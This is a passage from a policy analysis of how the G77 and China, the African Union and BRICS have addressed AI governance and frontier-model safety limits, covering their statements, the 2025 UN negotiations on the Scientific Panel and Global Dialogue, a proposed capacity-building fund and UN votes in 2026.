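"Risk" occurs ten times in the six speeches, seven of them on 8 May. In five of the ten it is a verb, and each time the risk is of inequality or exclusion, as in AI "risks reinforcing existing inequalities". The others include the "systemic risks" already discussed and the danger that AI trained on a few languages will erode the rest. "Safe" describes AI three times, once in each of the last three speeches, while "capacity-building" occurs 18 times.

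The simplest explanation is that these are the bloc's priorities. A diplomat with a few minutes to speak will use them on electricity, data and skills if her country lacks all three. The April list gives this explanation some support, because the Group named many missing topics and did not include severe risks from frontier models. The support is limited because the co-chairs' draft already included safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the Group had no need to request that topic.

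The bloc may also have left the subject out because its members disagreed. Several clearly had views on it, since members had signed warnings about catastrophic harm at Bletchley and plans for thresholds at Seoul. Two months after the Geneva speech, five members backed mandatory testing of frontier models, while India and Nigeria gave speeches that leaned against it. If those differences already existed in July, the bloc could not have agreed on a sentence for or against such tests.

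The same reasoning applies to the ladder-pulling charge, that rich countries use safety to shut others out. The session of 13 May was the natural place to make it, but the bloc did not, perhaps because few members believed it or because those who did could not persuade the rest. All ten texts also date from before September 2026, when company leaders backed a slowdown of frontier AI. The bloc said nothing about limits in them, but few people had pressed it on the subject by then.

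### Consensus, China and borrowed phrases

Bloc statements are weak evidence of what individual members want because every member can object to every line. *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77 and China* (Naeem, 2026) records that, two days before the ministers met in 2025, a Maldivian official thanked Iraq for its efforts to reach consensus on the ministers' draft declaration, then expressed a regret about the Group. The regret may not have concerned AI, but it shows that such views appear in national statements at officials' meetings, while the declaration is issued on behalf of all the ministers. A reader of the declaration can't tell which sentences the members wanted and which they only tolerated.

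China is part of this consensus, and its influence on the wording is visible in places. At Havana and in both ministerial declarations, the Group committed itself to "win-win" cooperation and to a "community of shared future for humankind", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy. China also gains more than most members from language against technology restrictions, since American controls on chips and investment are aimed largely at Chinese companies. The bloc's complaints about blocked technology therefore partly serve a technologically advanced country, though they also serve poorer members under sanctions, including Cuba and Iran. The texts don't show which members asked for which lines. The AI speeches don't name chips or export controls, and their general wording suits all of these governments.

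Much of the rest comes from older documents. At Havana the leaders called for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for science and technology. Six months later the American-led resolution on AI used nearly the same adjectives to describe a business environment. The ministers then used a longer list of them for AI cooperation and, in the same declarations, much the same list for the world trading system. The May 2026 request for technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms" repeats a phrase that the leaders used at Kampala for technology of every kind. Some wording also recurs across the AI speeches. On 8 May Uruguay ended its main argument by promising "tangible, just and development-oriented outcomes", as Iraq had done eight months before.

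A stock phrase is evidence of a long-standing grievance about trade or sanctions, which the drafters carried over to AI. Members may repeat it because they still mean it, but it would probably have appeared even if nobody had proposed an AI safety limit.

Sentences that aren't obviously based on older texts deserve more weight, because someone had to suggest them and no member blocked them. The lines on voluntary approaches and on standards seem to be examples. The first supports binding rules, and the second expresses concern about who could carry them out. A small country could easily hold both views and want rules strict enough to bind the companies whose AI models it buys but simple enough for its own ministry to apply.

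## What the African Union and the BRICS countries have said as groups

The African Union (AU) and BRICS have also spoken about AI. Both are smaller than the G77, where more than 130 governments have to accept every line of a text on AI. The AU has 55 member states, and BRICS has 11, according to Maiva D'Auria, who covered its 2025 summit for the host, Brazil. In July 2024, African ministers went further than the G77 on safety by proposing a board to review plans for large AI systems before anyone builds them. A year later, the BRICS leaders came closer than the G77 to the ladder-pulling charge when they warned against using technical standards to keep developing economies out of markets. Neither the AU's decisions nor the BRICS leaders' statement on AI contains an objection to safety limits as such.

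### Which texts are decisions of the Union

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. According to Akana and King'ori's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, representatives of all 55 members sit on that council, so the strategy is a decision of the Union. Each government still has to turn it into national policy, and the council set no penalty for governments that don't.

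The Union's Peace and Security Council, whose 15 elected states act on behalf of all the Union's members, also publishes decisions as communiqués. Its two broadest communiqués on AI are from June 2024 and April 2026.

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence has a lower standing. Delegates signed it at a summit in Kigali on 4 April 2025, according to CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI*, rather than at a meeting of the Union. Reports differ on how many countries took part. Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund* counts 54 signatories, while Deneys' *A is for Africa* reports that 52 countries were represented. A year later, the Peace and Security Council's communiqué acknowledged AI meetings in Addis Ababa and Algiers but not the Kigali summit.

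### A board to review large AI systems

The African Union strategy lists biased systems, lost jobs, disinformation, surveillance, and data centres' heavy use of water and power among the main risks of AI. The ministers put the AI divide on the same list, so they counted being left out as one of the dangers. They also feared that foreign AI technology, rather than foreign rules, could undermine national sovereignty.

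The ministers mostly used "safety" to mean the security of AI systems, that is, keeping intruders out and dealing quickly with breaches. But they also took a list of wider threats from a paper on frontier AI that the British government had published shortly before the Bletchley summit. The list covers cyberattacks and fraud, fake media that erodes trust in government, and physical danger once generative AI is part of critical infrastructure or military systems. The ministers added their own passage on military AI, which described how a system might wrongly predict a war and lead each side to arm against the other.

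The African Union's ministers mentioned existential risk once in their AI strategy, when they called for the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, to lead Africa's part in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". They didn't explain what those risks were or propose any policy on them. They evidently saw existential risk as a subject on which Africa should be heard, but they didn't address frontier models separately in the strategy.

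In a single line among the actions on governance, the ministers proposed an independent regional AI Ethics Board that "reviews applications from AI research groups" hoping to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential effect on African societies. The board would review each application before the system existed, much as a licensing body would.

The ministers didn't say whether the board could refuse an application, how large a system had to be to need review, or whether foreign companies would have to apply. A university group in Cape Town would probably apply, and a company in California probably wouldn't. African governments would then be restraining the continent's own late developers, which is nearly the opposite of the ladder-pulling charge. The proposal counts as weak support for safety limits, though someone who sees a review without the power to refuse as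 only advice could fairly say that the strategy doesn't address limits at all.

Other proposals would build up African capacity to check AI. The ministers wanted:

- independent national institutions to oversee AI and enforce standards
- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and a yearly conference on the subject
- contests in which people attack AI systems to find their faults
- checks on educational AI before schools use it
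- national rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems"

Most of these would apply to ordinary products. For example, a tutoring app can be tested before release, even though it isn't frontier AI.

The ministers also recommended learning from the EU's AI Act and from Canadian and British approaches to regulation, which they cited as examples of emerging good practice. They argued that risk-based regulation can spur innovation. Their recommendation suggests that they did not see rich countries' AI laws as a way to hold Africa back. But they complained about who takes part in making global rules, saying that developed countries host most of the meetings, travel is expensive, and Africa has few experts able to follow the technical discussions.

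### From access to control

The strategy contains much more about access than about severe risk. In 2023 Africa had about 15% of the world's people and 1.8% of its large data centres, by the ministers' figures, and met only about a tenth of its own demand for data-centre capacity. The ministers asked for shared pools of data, energy-efficient data centres and AI teaching that starts in primary school. They also wanted AI that works in African languages, because they thought English-language models spread the worldviews of advanced countries.

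The African Union expected most of the money for its AI plans to come from African governments and businesses, so that AI capabilities would be "sovereign". It proposed a regional fund for responsible AI that would draw on foreign donors too, but gave no sum. Its timetable set fundraising and new institutions for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027 and the core projects from 2028.

A month earlier, the African Union Peace and Security Council had made a more modest request in its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, which encouraged African governments to press for "equal access and utilization" of AI products and services by developing countries. A country that only wanted to buy AI, not build it, could make the same request. The Council also called for the "urgent development of a Global Compact" on AI. It didn't specify what the compact should contain, so this isn't support for a safety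 limit, but it suggests that the Council didn't fear global AI rules in general. The Council also wanted a common African position on the law governing AI in armed conflict, a subject that the American-led and Chinese-led General Assembly resolutions both left out.

By April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council, meeting at ministerial level, wanted much more control over AI. In *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, the ministers reaffirmed Africa's "sovereign right" to harness AI and wanted Africa to "shape and control its AI technology". They called for industrial policies that support keeping data within a country's borders, technology transfer, and "disclosure of source code to ensure digital catchup".

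That last demand resembles the freedom Chang wanted for developing countries in trade, but it concerns trade secrets rather than safety rules. Source code alone would not give an African company a frontier model. The company would also need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough chips to run it. The demand could still conflict with a future safety limit, such as a licence that required developers to keep details of their most dangerous models secret. It could also help with safety, since an African regulator could inspect a system more easily with access to its code.

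The ministers were worried about cybercrime, disinformation, violence aided by technology and the use of AI as a weapon. They wanted rules consistent with "meaningful human control". In the paragraph listing these dangers, they also highlighted the need to close gaps in electricity, computing power, data and expertise, apparently because a country that lacks these can't protect itself. They didn't mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or testing before release, so the communiqué does not address safety limits.

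The Council first asked for a Common African Position on AI in June 2024. Twenty-two months later, it was still urging the Commission to finish it quickly. Until the position was finished, African diplomats would have no detailed Union position on AI and security to take into talks about frontier AI.

### Sixty billion dollars at Kigali

AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* lists the Kigali declaration's three aims, none of which is a limit on AI. They are to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to lead the world in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive" adoption, and to foster the responsible design, use and governance of AI in Africa.

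The commitments are more specific. CIL (2025), a centre for international law at the National University of Singapore, listed them as training and research, open data, "sovereign compute infrastructure" spread across the continent, national governance frameworks, an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Owning the computers matters to a government that fears a foreign supplier could cut it off because of an export control, a safety rule or an unpaid bill.

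The $60 billion is a target, and nobody had yet paid it in. The money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources, according to Khoza (2025), in *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. Governments endorsed the Africa AI Council only "in principle", according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025). In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the AU Commission to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI, without giving a sum. It's unclear whether this is the Kigali fund or the one in the continental strategy.

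### What the BRICS leaders agreed in Rio

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Their *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) reaffirmed consensus as part of how the group works, and they issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. D'Auria reported that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed that statement.

In the statement, the BRICS leaders said the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and that countries should avoid fragmented and duplicated efforts "at all costs". They limited their guidelines to non-military AI. Later the same month, China proposed its own international AI organisation, WAICO.

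They declared that all countries, whatever their stage of development, "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They also defended each country's right to set its own rules within its jurisdiction. Like the line on equal opportunities in China's General Assembly resolution, this counts more clearly against restricting AI to a group of approved countries than against requiring every developer to pass a test, though someone could also quote it against a worldwide safety limit.

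The BRICS leaders came closest to the ladder-pulling charge when they said countries must not allow anyone to use technical standards as "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies". This wording suggests that somebody might put up the barrier on purpose, which is an important part of the charge, though the leaders accused no one. The G77's similar warning of May 2026 was about standards that countries lack the capacity to implement, which could happen without anyone intending it. The BRICS leaders also wanted standards to ensure that AI is safe and reliable, and asked for governments and UN agencies to help write them. They didn't propose exempting late developers from these standards.

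Their complaint about technology restrictions was mild, and far less blunt than the one the G77's leaders had made in Havana two years earlier. They wanted cooperation to improve access to "AI technology and critical components", which presumably include advanced chips, and no barriers to "global AI development and supply chains". They did not mention export controls or the United States.

On intellectual property, they asked for a balance between moving technology across countries and protecting copyright, with fair payment and protection against unauthorised use by AI developers. They encouraged open-source development and open models that need few resources, partly because outsiders can audit them. A ban on openly releasing the most capable models would go against this preference, which the G77 shares.

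The leaders acknowledged "immediate and long-term risks" and wanted people to keep ultimate authority over AI. They listed fraud, computer attacks, other cybercrime and data manipulation as misuses. They asked for independent audits to address biased systems, but not as a condition of release.

Near the end of the statement, under a heading that calls for prudence, the leaders discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. They wanted AGI research to be ethical and its deployment responsible, with the aim of faster economic growth. They said they feared that "a few actors" would control AGI, which could worsen inequality and make other countries dependent. They didn't mention people losing control of it. A licence that only those already ahead in AI could get would concentrate control further, whereas a cap like the one *India's AI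 Gambit* proposed would hold them back. The leaders suggested neither, and the statement doesn't address safety limits.

### BRICS in 2026

India chaired BRICS in 2026. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but could not agree on a joint statement because of the Iran war, so India issued a chair's statement instead (*Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*, 2026). According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, the chair's statement described AI as an opportunity for growth and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. The lack of agreement makes it weaker evidence of the members' views than the Rio statement.

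The BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September. In it, they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. The text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) also repeats their commitment to giving developing countries a greater part in global decisions. At the summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for equal participation in setting international rules for AI and said that the Global South should be a "rule shaper", according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026).

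In late October, after company leaders had backed a slowdown of frontier AI, members of BRICS parliaments met in the same city and supported equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Parliamentarians don't speak for governments, but BRICS leaders had expressed the same priority before the slowdown was proposed.

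### The same words, different interests

| Text | Standing | On safety | On access and control | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union Peace and Security Council, June 2024 | Decision of the Union | A Global Compact on AI; rules for military use | Equal access to AI products | Says nothing about limits |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | Decision of the Union | Review of large systems; one mention of existential risk | Computing power, data, skills, languages; a fund with no sum | Supports limits, weakly |
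| Kigali declaration, April 2025 | Summit declaration | Trustworthy and responsible AI | African-controlled computing; $60 billion fund | No limit among its aims |
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | Agreed by the leaders | Long-term risks; prudence on AGI | Right to develop AI; access to components | Says nothing about limits |
| African Union Peace and Security Council, April 2026 | Decision of the Union | Misuse; human control | Source code; technology transfer; a fund with no sum | Says nothing about limits |

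Both groups want a larger part in making the rules and better access to technology, but their members start from very different positions. The AU's strategy lists China, India, the United States and Europe as world leaders in AI research and describes Africa's own investment in it as insignificant. A right to develop AI protects Chinese companies that already build frontier models, while for Ethiopia, also a BRICS member, it would mostly protect work that has yet to begin.

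Both groups also ask for access to critical components in similar words, but ending export controls would help China much sooner than it would help most of Africa. Chinese companies could use more advanced chips almost at once, whereas most African countries would first need reliable electricity and somewhere to install them.

The two groups' interests conflict on some questions. If African governments required suppliers to disclose source code and keep data in the country, those rules would burden Chinese and Indian companies as well as American ones. The BRICS leaders wanted developing countries to have access to good data, but with respect for intellectual property and national security, which gives a supplier two grounds for refusing access. Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa belong to both groups and may be on both sides of that argument. Ethiopia was chairing the Peace and Security Council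 when it asked for source code.

The members of each group also disagree about safety limits, but their joint texts do not show this. Nine days after the BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, while Brazil, China, India and Indonesia did not. Of the African Union's members, only Kenya and South Africa backed it at launch.

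## What they bargained for: capacity, money and access

In June 2025 the Group of 77 and China said it could not support a draft UN resolution on AI that would set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The draft listed safe AI first among the Dialogue's topics. A new draft a week later left the line on safe AI unchanged but expanded the line on "capacity gaps" from two words to 41.

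In a negotiation, unlike in a speech, the G77 has to choose which demands are worth delaying a text for. The demands it gives up show as much about its priorities as the ones it keeps. Governments did most of this bargaining behind closed doors, but the UN published the drafts and the G77 published its main demands.

### Eight months of drafts

The General Assembly had decided in September 2024 to create both bodies but left their terms for later. Talks began in January 2025, led by ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. Kenya represented the G77 throughout. The talks ended on 26 August, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus.

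In February the G77 said it wanted the panel to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, with a plenary of government representatives at the top, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent scientists. It also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly for developing countries. It wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations and shared frameworks for governing AI. In March the G77 also asked for fellowships or training programmes, and "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the experts.

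CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describe the first two versions. The third version is the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and the later drafts have the same title.

| Version | Who picks the experts | Capacity-building | What follows from the Dialogue |
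|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Share programmes | Co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominees of states | Share programmes; identify gaps | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40, considering states' nominations | "Capacity gaps" | A chapter in a later UN review |
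| Third revision, 24 June | As in the second | The 41-word clause; a paragraph on UN agencies | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Secretary-General proposes 40; no mention of states' nominations | Same clause; weaker paragraph | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | Secretary-General proposes 40, considering states' nominations | As in the fourth | Consultations on "common understandings" |

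The G77 refused the second revision, which had cut several things it wanted, including the declaration and a "Plenary on AI". The plenary, a body under the General Assembly, would have met twice a year and discussed the panel's work, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted. According to Global Partners Digital, the Group wanted arrangements that prioritized helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulation. This suggests that the Group did not oppose AI regulation in general, though such national laws need not cover frontier models.

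The United Nations published the third revision on 24 June. Under its longer clause on capacity, the Dialogue would discuss using existing UN programmes to bridge AI divides, helping developing countries get AI applications, and building up their high-performance computing. The revision also added open-source software and open AI models as a topic, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) pointed out. The clause on capacity reached the final text intact, but a new paragraph on capacity-building by UN agencies was weakened. In the June version, the Assembly decided that the two bodies "shall contribute" to that work. In the July version, it only stressed that they would inform the work and encouraged the agencies to take their findings into account.

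On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which meant the text would stand unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one government presumably did, because the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted almost six weeks later, differs from the United Nations draft of 17 July in two places that mattered to the G77. It restored states' nominations for the panel and reduced the promised declaration to consultations among governments. The G77 appears to have accepted a weaker result from the Dialogue in exchange for the nominations, but no public record shows who proposed this.

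### What the Group would not give up

On the day of adoption, Iraq said on behalf of the G77 that the group had shown flexibility, but that nobody should mistake this for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". It put "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" first among these. The others were a role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies under government control. The Group called the result balanced and said it was pleased to join the consensus.

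Neither safety nor protection from safety rules was among the priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, raised different concerns, stressing the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to companies and civil society as well as governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The visible disagreement was over how much control governments should have. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reported that Iran said the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". A government could want that control whatever the panel studied, so the demand does not by itself show a position on AI safety.

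The Group settled for very little money. The Secretary-General was to support both bodies "within existing resources", and travel support for delegates from developing countries would depend on voluntary contributions. The resolution leaves out the fellowships and the power to commission studies. Rahimi-Midani complained that the resolution acknowledged gaps in capacity but put off solving them. Perhaps the Group accepted this because it had no way to make anyone pay. It evidently still cared enough about capacity to delay the text for a clause that only put the subject on an agenda.

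At least in Kenya's case, bargaining hard for capacity was compatible with supporting a safety limit. Iraq thanked Kenya for eight months of "steadfast dedication to the Group's priorities". Thirteen months later, President Ruto backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### Whether the Group tried to keep risk off the panel's desk

In February the G77 asked for assessments of AI's "risks, opportunities, and governance" and for annual reports on capabilities, risks and gaps in policy. It did not try to keep risk out of the panel's work, even though the panel's findings could one day justify limits on frontier AI. A bloc that regarded safety as a pretext for holding developing countries back would have had a reason to try.

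The Group's suggested topics leaned towards benefits, though. It listed five under opportunities, two under governance and one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems". That phrase could include an AI system that escapes human control, but the Group didn't elaborate on it. The topics under opportunities were more specific and included connectivity, interoperability and the UN's development goals.

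The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which the two ambassadors summed up the first consultations, proposed that the panel look for emerging developments and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The G77 responded in March, commending the paper and going through it point by point. It objected to the selection committee, to later reviews of both bodies and to combining the Dialogue with existing meetings, but not to early warnings. The second revision omitted the early warnings, and it is unclear who wanted them removed.

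The panel's job in the final text is to produce a yearly report that synthesises existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI and does not prescribe policy. The G77 had wanted a wider remit that included original studies and special reports on new trends, but it did not seek to change the scope of the part on risk specifically.

Two of the G77's demands could still have weakened the panel's warnings. The G77 wanted both bodies to focus on sustainable development, which might have drawn attention away from severe risks. It also wanted a plenary of governments. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a similar rule for AI could have let a few governments, including the two that lead in AI, soften findings they disliked. The G77 did not get the plenary, so the panel can issue unwelcome warnings more freely than it could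 have under the G77's design.

### A fund with a target

In September 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI. Governments then asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to finance capacity-building. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

The report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries lack reliable electricity and connectivity, have hardly any AI specialists and mostly have no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic computers in universities or ministries and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries build foundation models. The money would go mainly to tier 0, to move a first group of countries up to tier 1 within two to four years. Most of them would still be very far from building a frontier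 model.

The sums are small for the task. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would get about $33 million. The same report mentions that the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment in early 2025, more than sixty times the fund's upper target. It also warns that several recent funding announcements did not clearly identify the source of the money. Even if the $60 billion fund planned at Kigali reached every African country, the 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent initiatives.

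Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and all contributions would be voluntary. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. Another option was for creditors to cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the equivalent on AI skills and infrastructure. That would suit heavily indebted governments, but it would also let creditors influence how those governments spent the money.

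In January 2026 the G77 welcomed Guterres's report. At the New Delhi summit in February, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). In April the G77 complained that the fund was missing from the draft programme for the Geneva Dialogue. In June the UN's public tracker of such commitments listed only one milestone for the fund, the submission of Guterres's report, and marked it as completed (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had listed American cuts to UN funding among the barriers to launching a fund. It is unclear whether any donor had pledged money to the fund by late 2026.

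### Training, computing power and technology

China has provided some training, a modest result but a more tangible one than the fund could show. With Zambia, it runs a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN. According to *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026), the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China in about two years, bringing together nearly 200 representatives of member states, or about one per UN member on average. Another workshop, for Africa and Asia-Pacific, was due later in May 2026. These are China's own figures, and attendance doesn't show what anyone learned.

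The capacity clause of the 2025 resolution, 79/325, lists computing power as a subject for the Dialogue to discuss, but it doesn't commit anyone to providing computers or money. Guterres's report is more practical and suggests that companies could donate compute credits (free time on their computers) and that countries could share equipment "for experimental purposes". This would help a ministry adapt an existing open model to a local language, but training a frontier model would take far more computing power. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reported that civil society groups from developing countries wanted a "global facility for public compute", which governments had not agreed to in the resolution. It is unclear how much computing power donors had provided by late 2026.

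Technology transfer fared worse. Both General Assembly resolutions of 2024 had called for it "on mutually agreed terms", but resolution 79/325 does not contain the phrase "technology transfer". Nor did the G77 use it in its statements of January, February and March 2025, or on the day of adoption. Kenya may have asked for it in private. If it didn't, the Group left one of its oldest demands out of the bargaining, perhaps because the talks were about how to set up two bodies and the 2024 resolutions already covered it. The G77 asked for technology transfer again in January 2026, and in February, when the Assembly appointed the panel, it listed technology transfer among the priorities for cooperation on AI.

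### Places on the panel, and in writing standards

The G77 got much of what it asked for on representation. The resolution requires geographical balance on the 40-member panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality. One of the panel's two co-chairs must come from a developing country, as must one of the Dialogue's. The resolution doesn't guarantee developing countries a set number of seats, but the Secretary-General had more than 2,600 applicants to choose from, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The G77 supported his list of members, acknowledged his efforts on geographical representation and regretted that the list went to a vote.

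These seats are for scientists who serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan professor on the panel does not speak for Kenya. The Group had wanted a plenary of governments but did not get one.

Developing countries got less of what they wanted on standard-setting. In February and March 2025 the G77 asked for a track of the Dialogue in which governments would discuss "governance standard-setting". The resolution contains no such track. Governments may discuss how to make their approaches to AI compatible, but the resolution neither lets the Dialogue set standards nor gives developing countries seats in the bodies that do. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, described the Dialogue as giving every government "an equal seat". That is true of the meeting, and it helps address the complaint about exclusion from discussions. But such a seat is worth much less than one in a body that could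 license a model, because the Dialogue can't adopt binding rules.

Developing countries' demand for a say in AI governance also divided the major powers. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the American official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. On this occasion, developing countries were asking for more international control of AI, which the United States, the leading AI power, opposed altogether.

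### What survived Geneva

The first full Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, without a vote, so it shows what they thought most delegations could accept.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging convergence. The first is that AI could do much for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that deep divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government or company can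 govern AI alone.

The four areas strongly reflect the request for capacity. CADE's account adds that developing countries should become able to develop, shape and govern AI, which goes beyond the help with using applications that the 2025 resolution mentions. The four areas also include investment, but give no figure and name no fund. Technology transfer became "access to relevant technologies and resources", which a company could satisfy by selling a subscription. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) had asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", and the four areas contain neither.

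Safety limits did no better, since none of the co-chairs' four areas includes testing frontier models or slowing their development. The co-chairs did want governments to weigh AI's opportunities against its risks. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will hold the consultations on "common understandings" that replaced the declaration. That will be governments' first chance within this process to trade a safety limit for access.

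### If a safety limit came with funded access

Suppose governments there agreed to require an independent test of every model above some high threshold, and donors filled the $3 billion fund as part of the same deal.

The deal would help most with the complaint about capacity. In May 2026 the G77 objected to standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement, and money for regulators and evaluators would address that fairly directly. Guterres's fund would pay for training officials as well as for computers and data, so it would need only a modest change to cover testing. The deal would also ease the complaint about being left behind, though $33 million per country would not end it.

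The fund would do less to answer the strict ladder-pulling charge. A test that cost $50 million might keep a new company out of the market, and the fund could pay for only 60 such tests. The money is also meant mainly for tier 0 countries, which will probably have no company near the threshold for many years. India or Brazil might have one sooner but would be unlikely to qualify for much of the money. Answering the charge would take a different subsidy, such as free public testing for any developer that reached the threshold after the leaders.

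Money would not settle who decides, either. The G77 bargained for capacity and nominations together and listed both as core priorities, which suggests that it would not accept one in place of the other. A fund might even worsen the dispute. Guterres proposed a steering committee that would include donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. If the donors were also the countries that wrote the test, poorer governments would depend on them for both the money and the test.

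Objections about sovereignty would also remain. The BRICS leaders asserted a right to develop AI, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to choose how to deploy its own models. A grant wouldn't restore that choice to a country whose model had failed the test. A fund also couldn't buy chips that export controls forbid, so Cuba and Iran would still have the same grounds for complaint.

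By mid-2026 the Group had been asking for capacity for a year and a half and had obtained only a clause, a report and a target. Its negotiators would have good reason not to rely on promises and to want the money before the limit took effect, while donors would probably want the limit first. One possible solution is the funding model of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which Guterres's report describes. Donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds against them, so the money arrives early.

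Some governments think the danger is exaggerated, as Nigeria's vice president implied when he refused to surrender to "paranoia". Funded access gives them no new reason to believe in the risk. They might still accept a safety limit if the access were worth enough, but they would have little reason to keep to it once the funding stopped.

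## How they voted when the UN divided

The General Assembly usually adopts its texts on civilian AI without a vote, so governments seldom have to reveal their positions. Two votes in 2026 were exceptions. In February, only two developing countries went on record as not supporting the members of the Scientific Panel. In November, the G77 split over a Russian draft on AI governance, with at least 56 members not voting for it. Neither vote concerned a limit on frontier AI. The Assembly's votes on weapons have come closer to being votes on limits, and most developing countries voted yes.

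### The American objection to the panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to two, with two abstentions, to approve the 40 scientists whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. The United States had asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

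Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UN's account includes no reason for Paraguay's or Tunisia's vote. Paraguay may have been siding with the United States, since it had sponsored only the American resolution in 2024 and voted on the American side again in November 2026. Ukraine's reason was unrelated to AI policy. It objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links with a state-owned bank. Tunisia may also have objected to someone on the list of experts, or it may have had a different reason.

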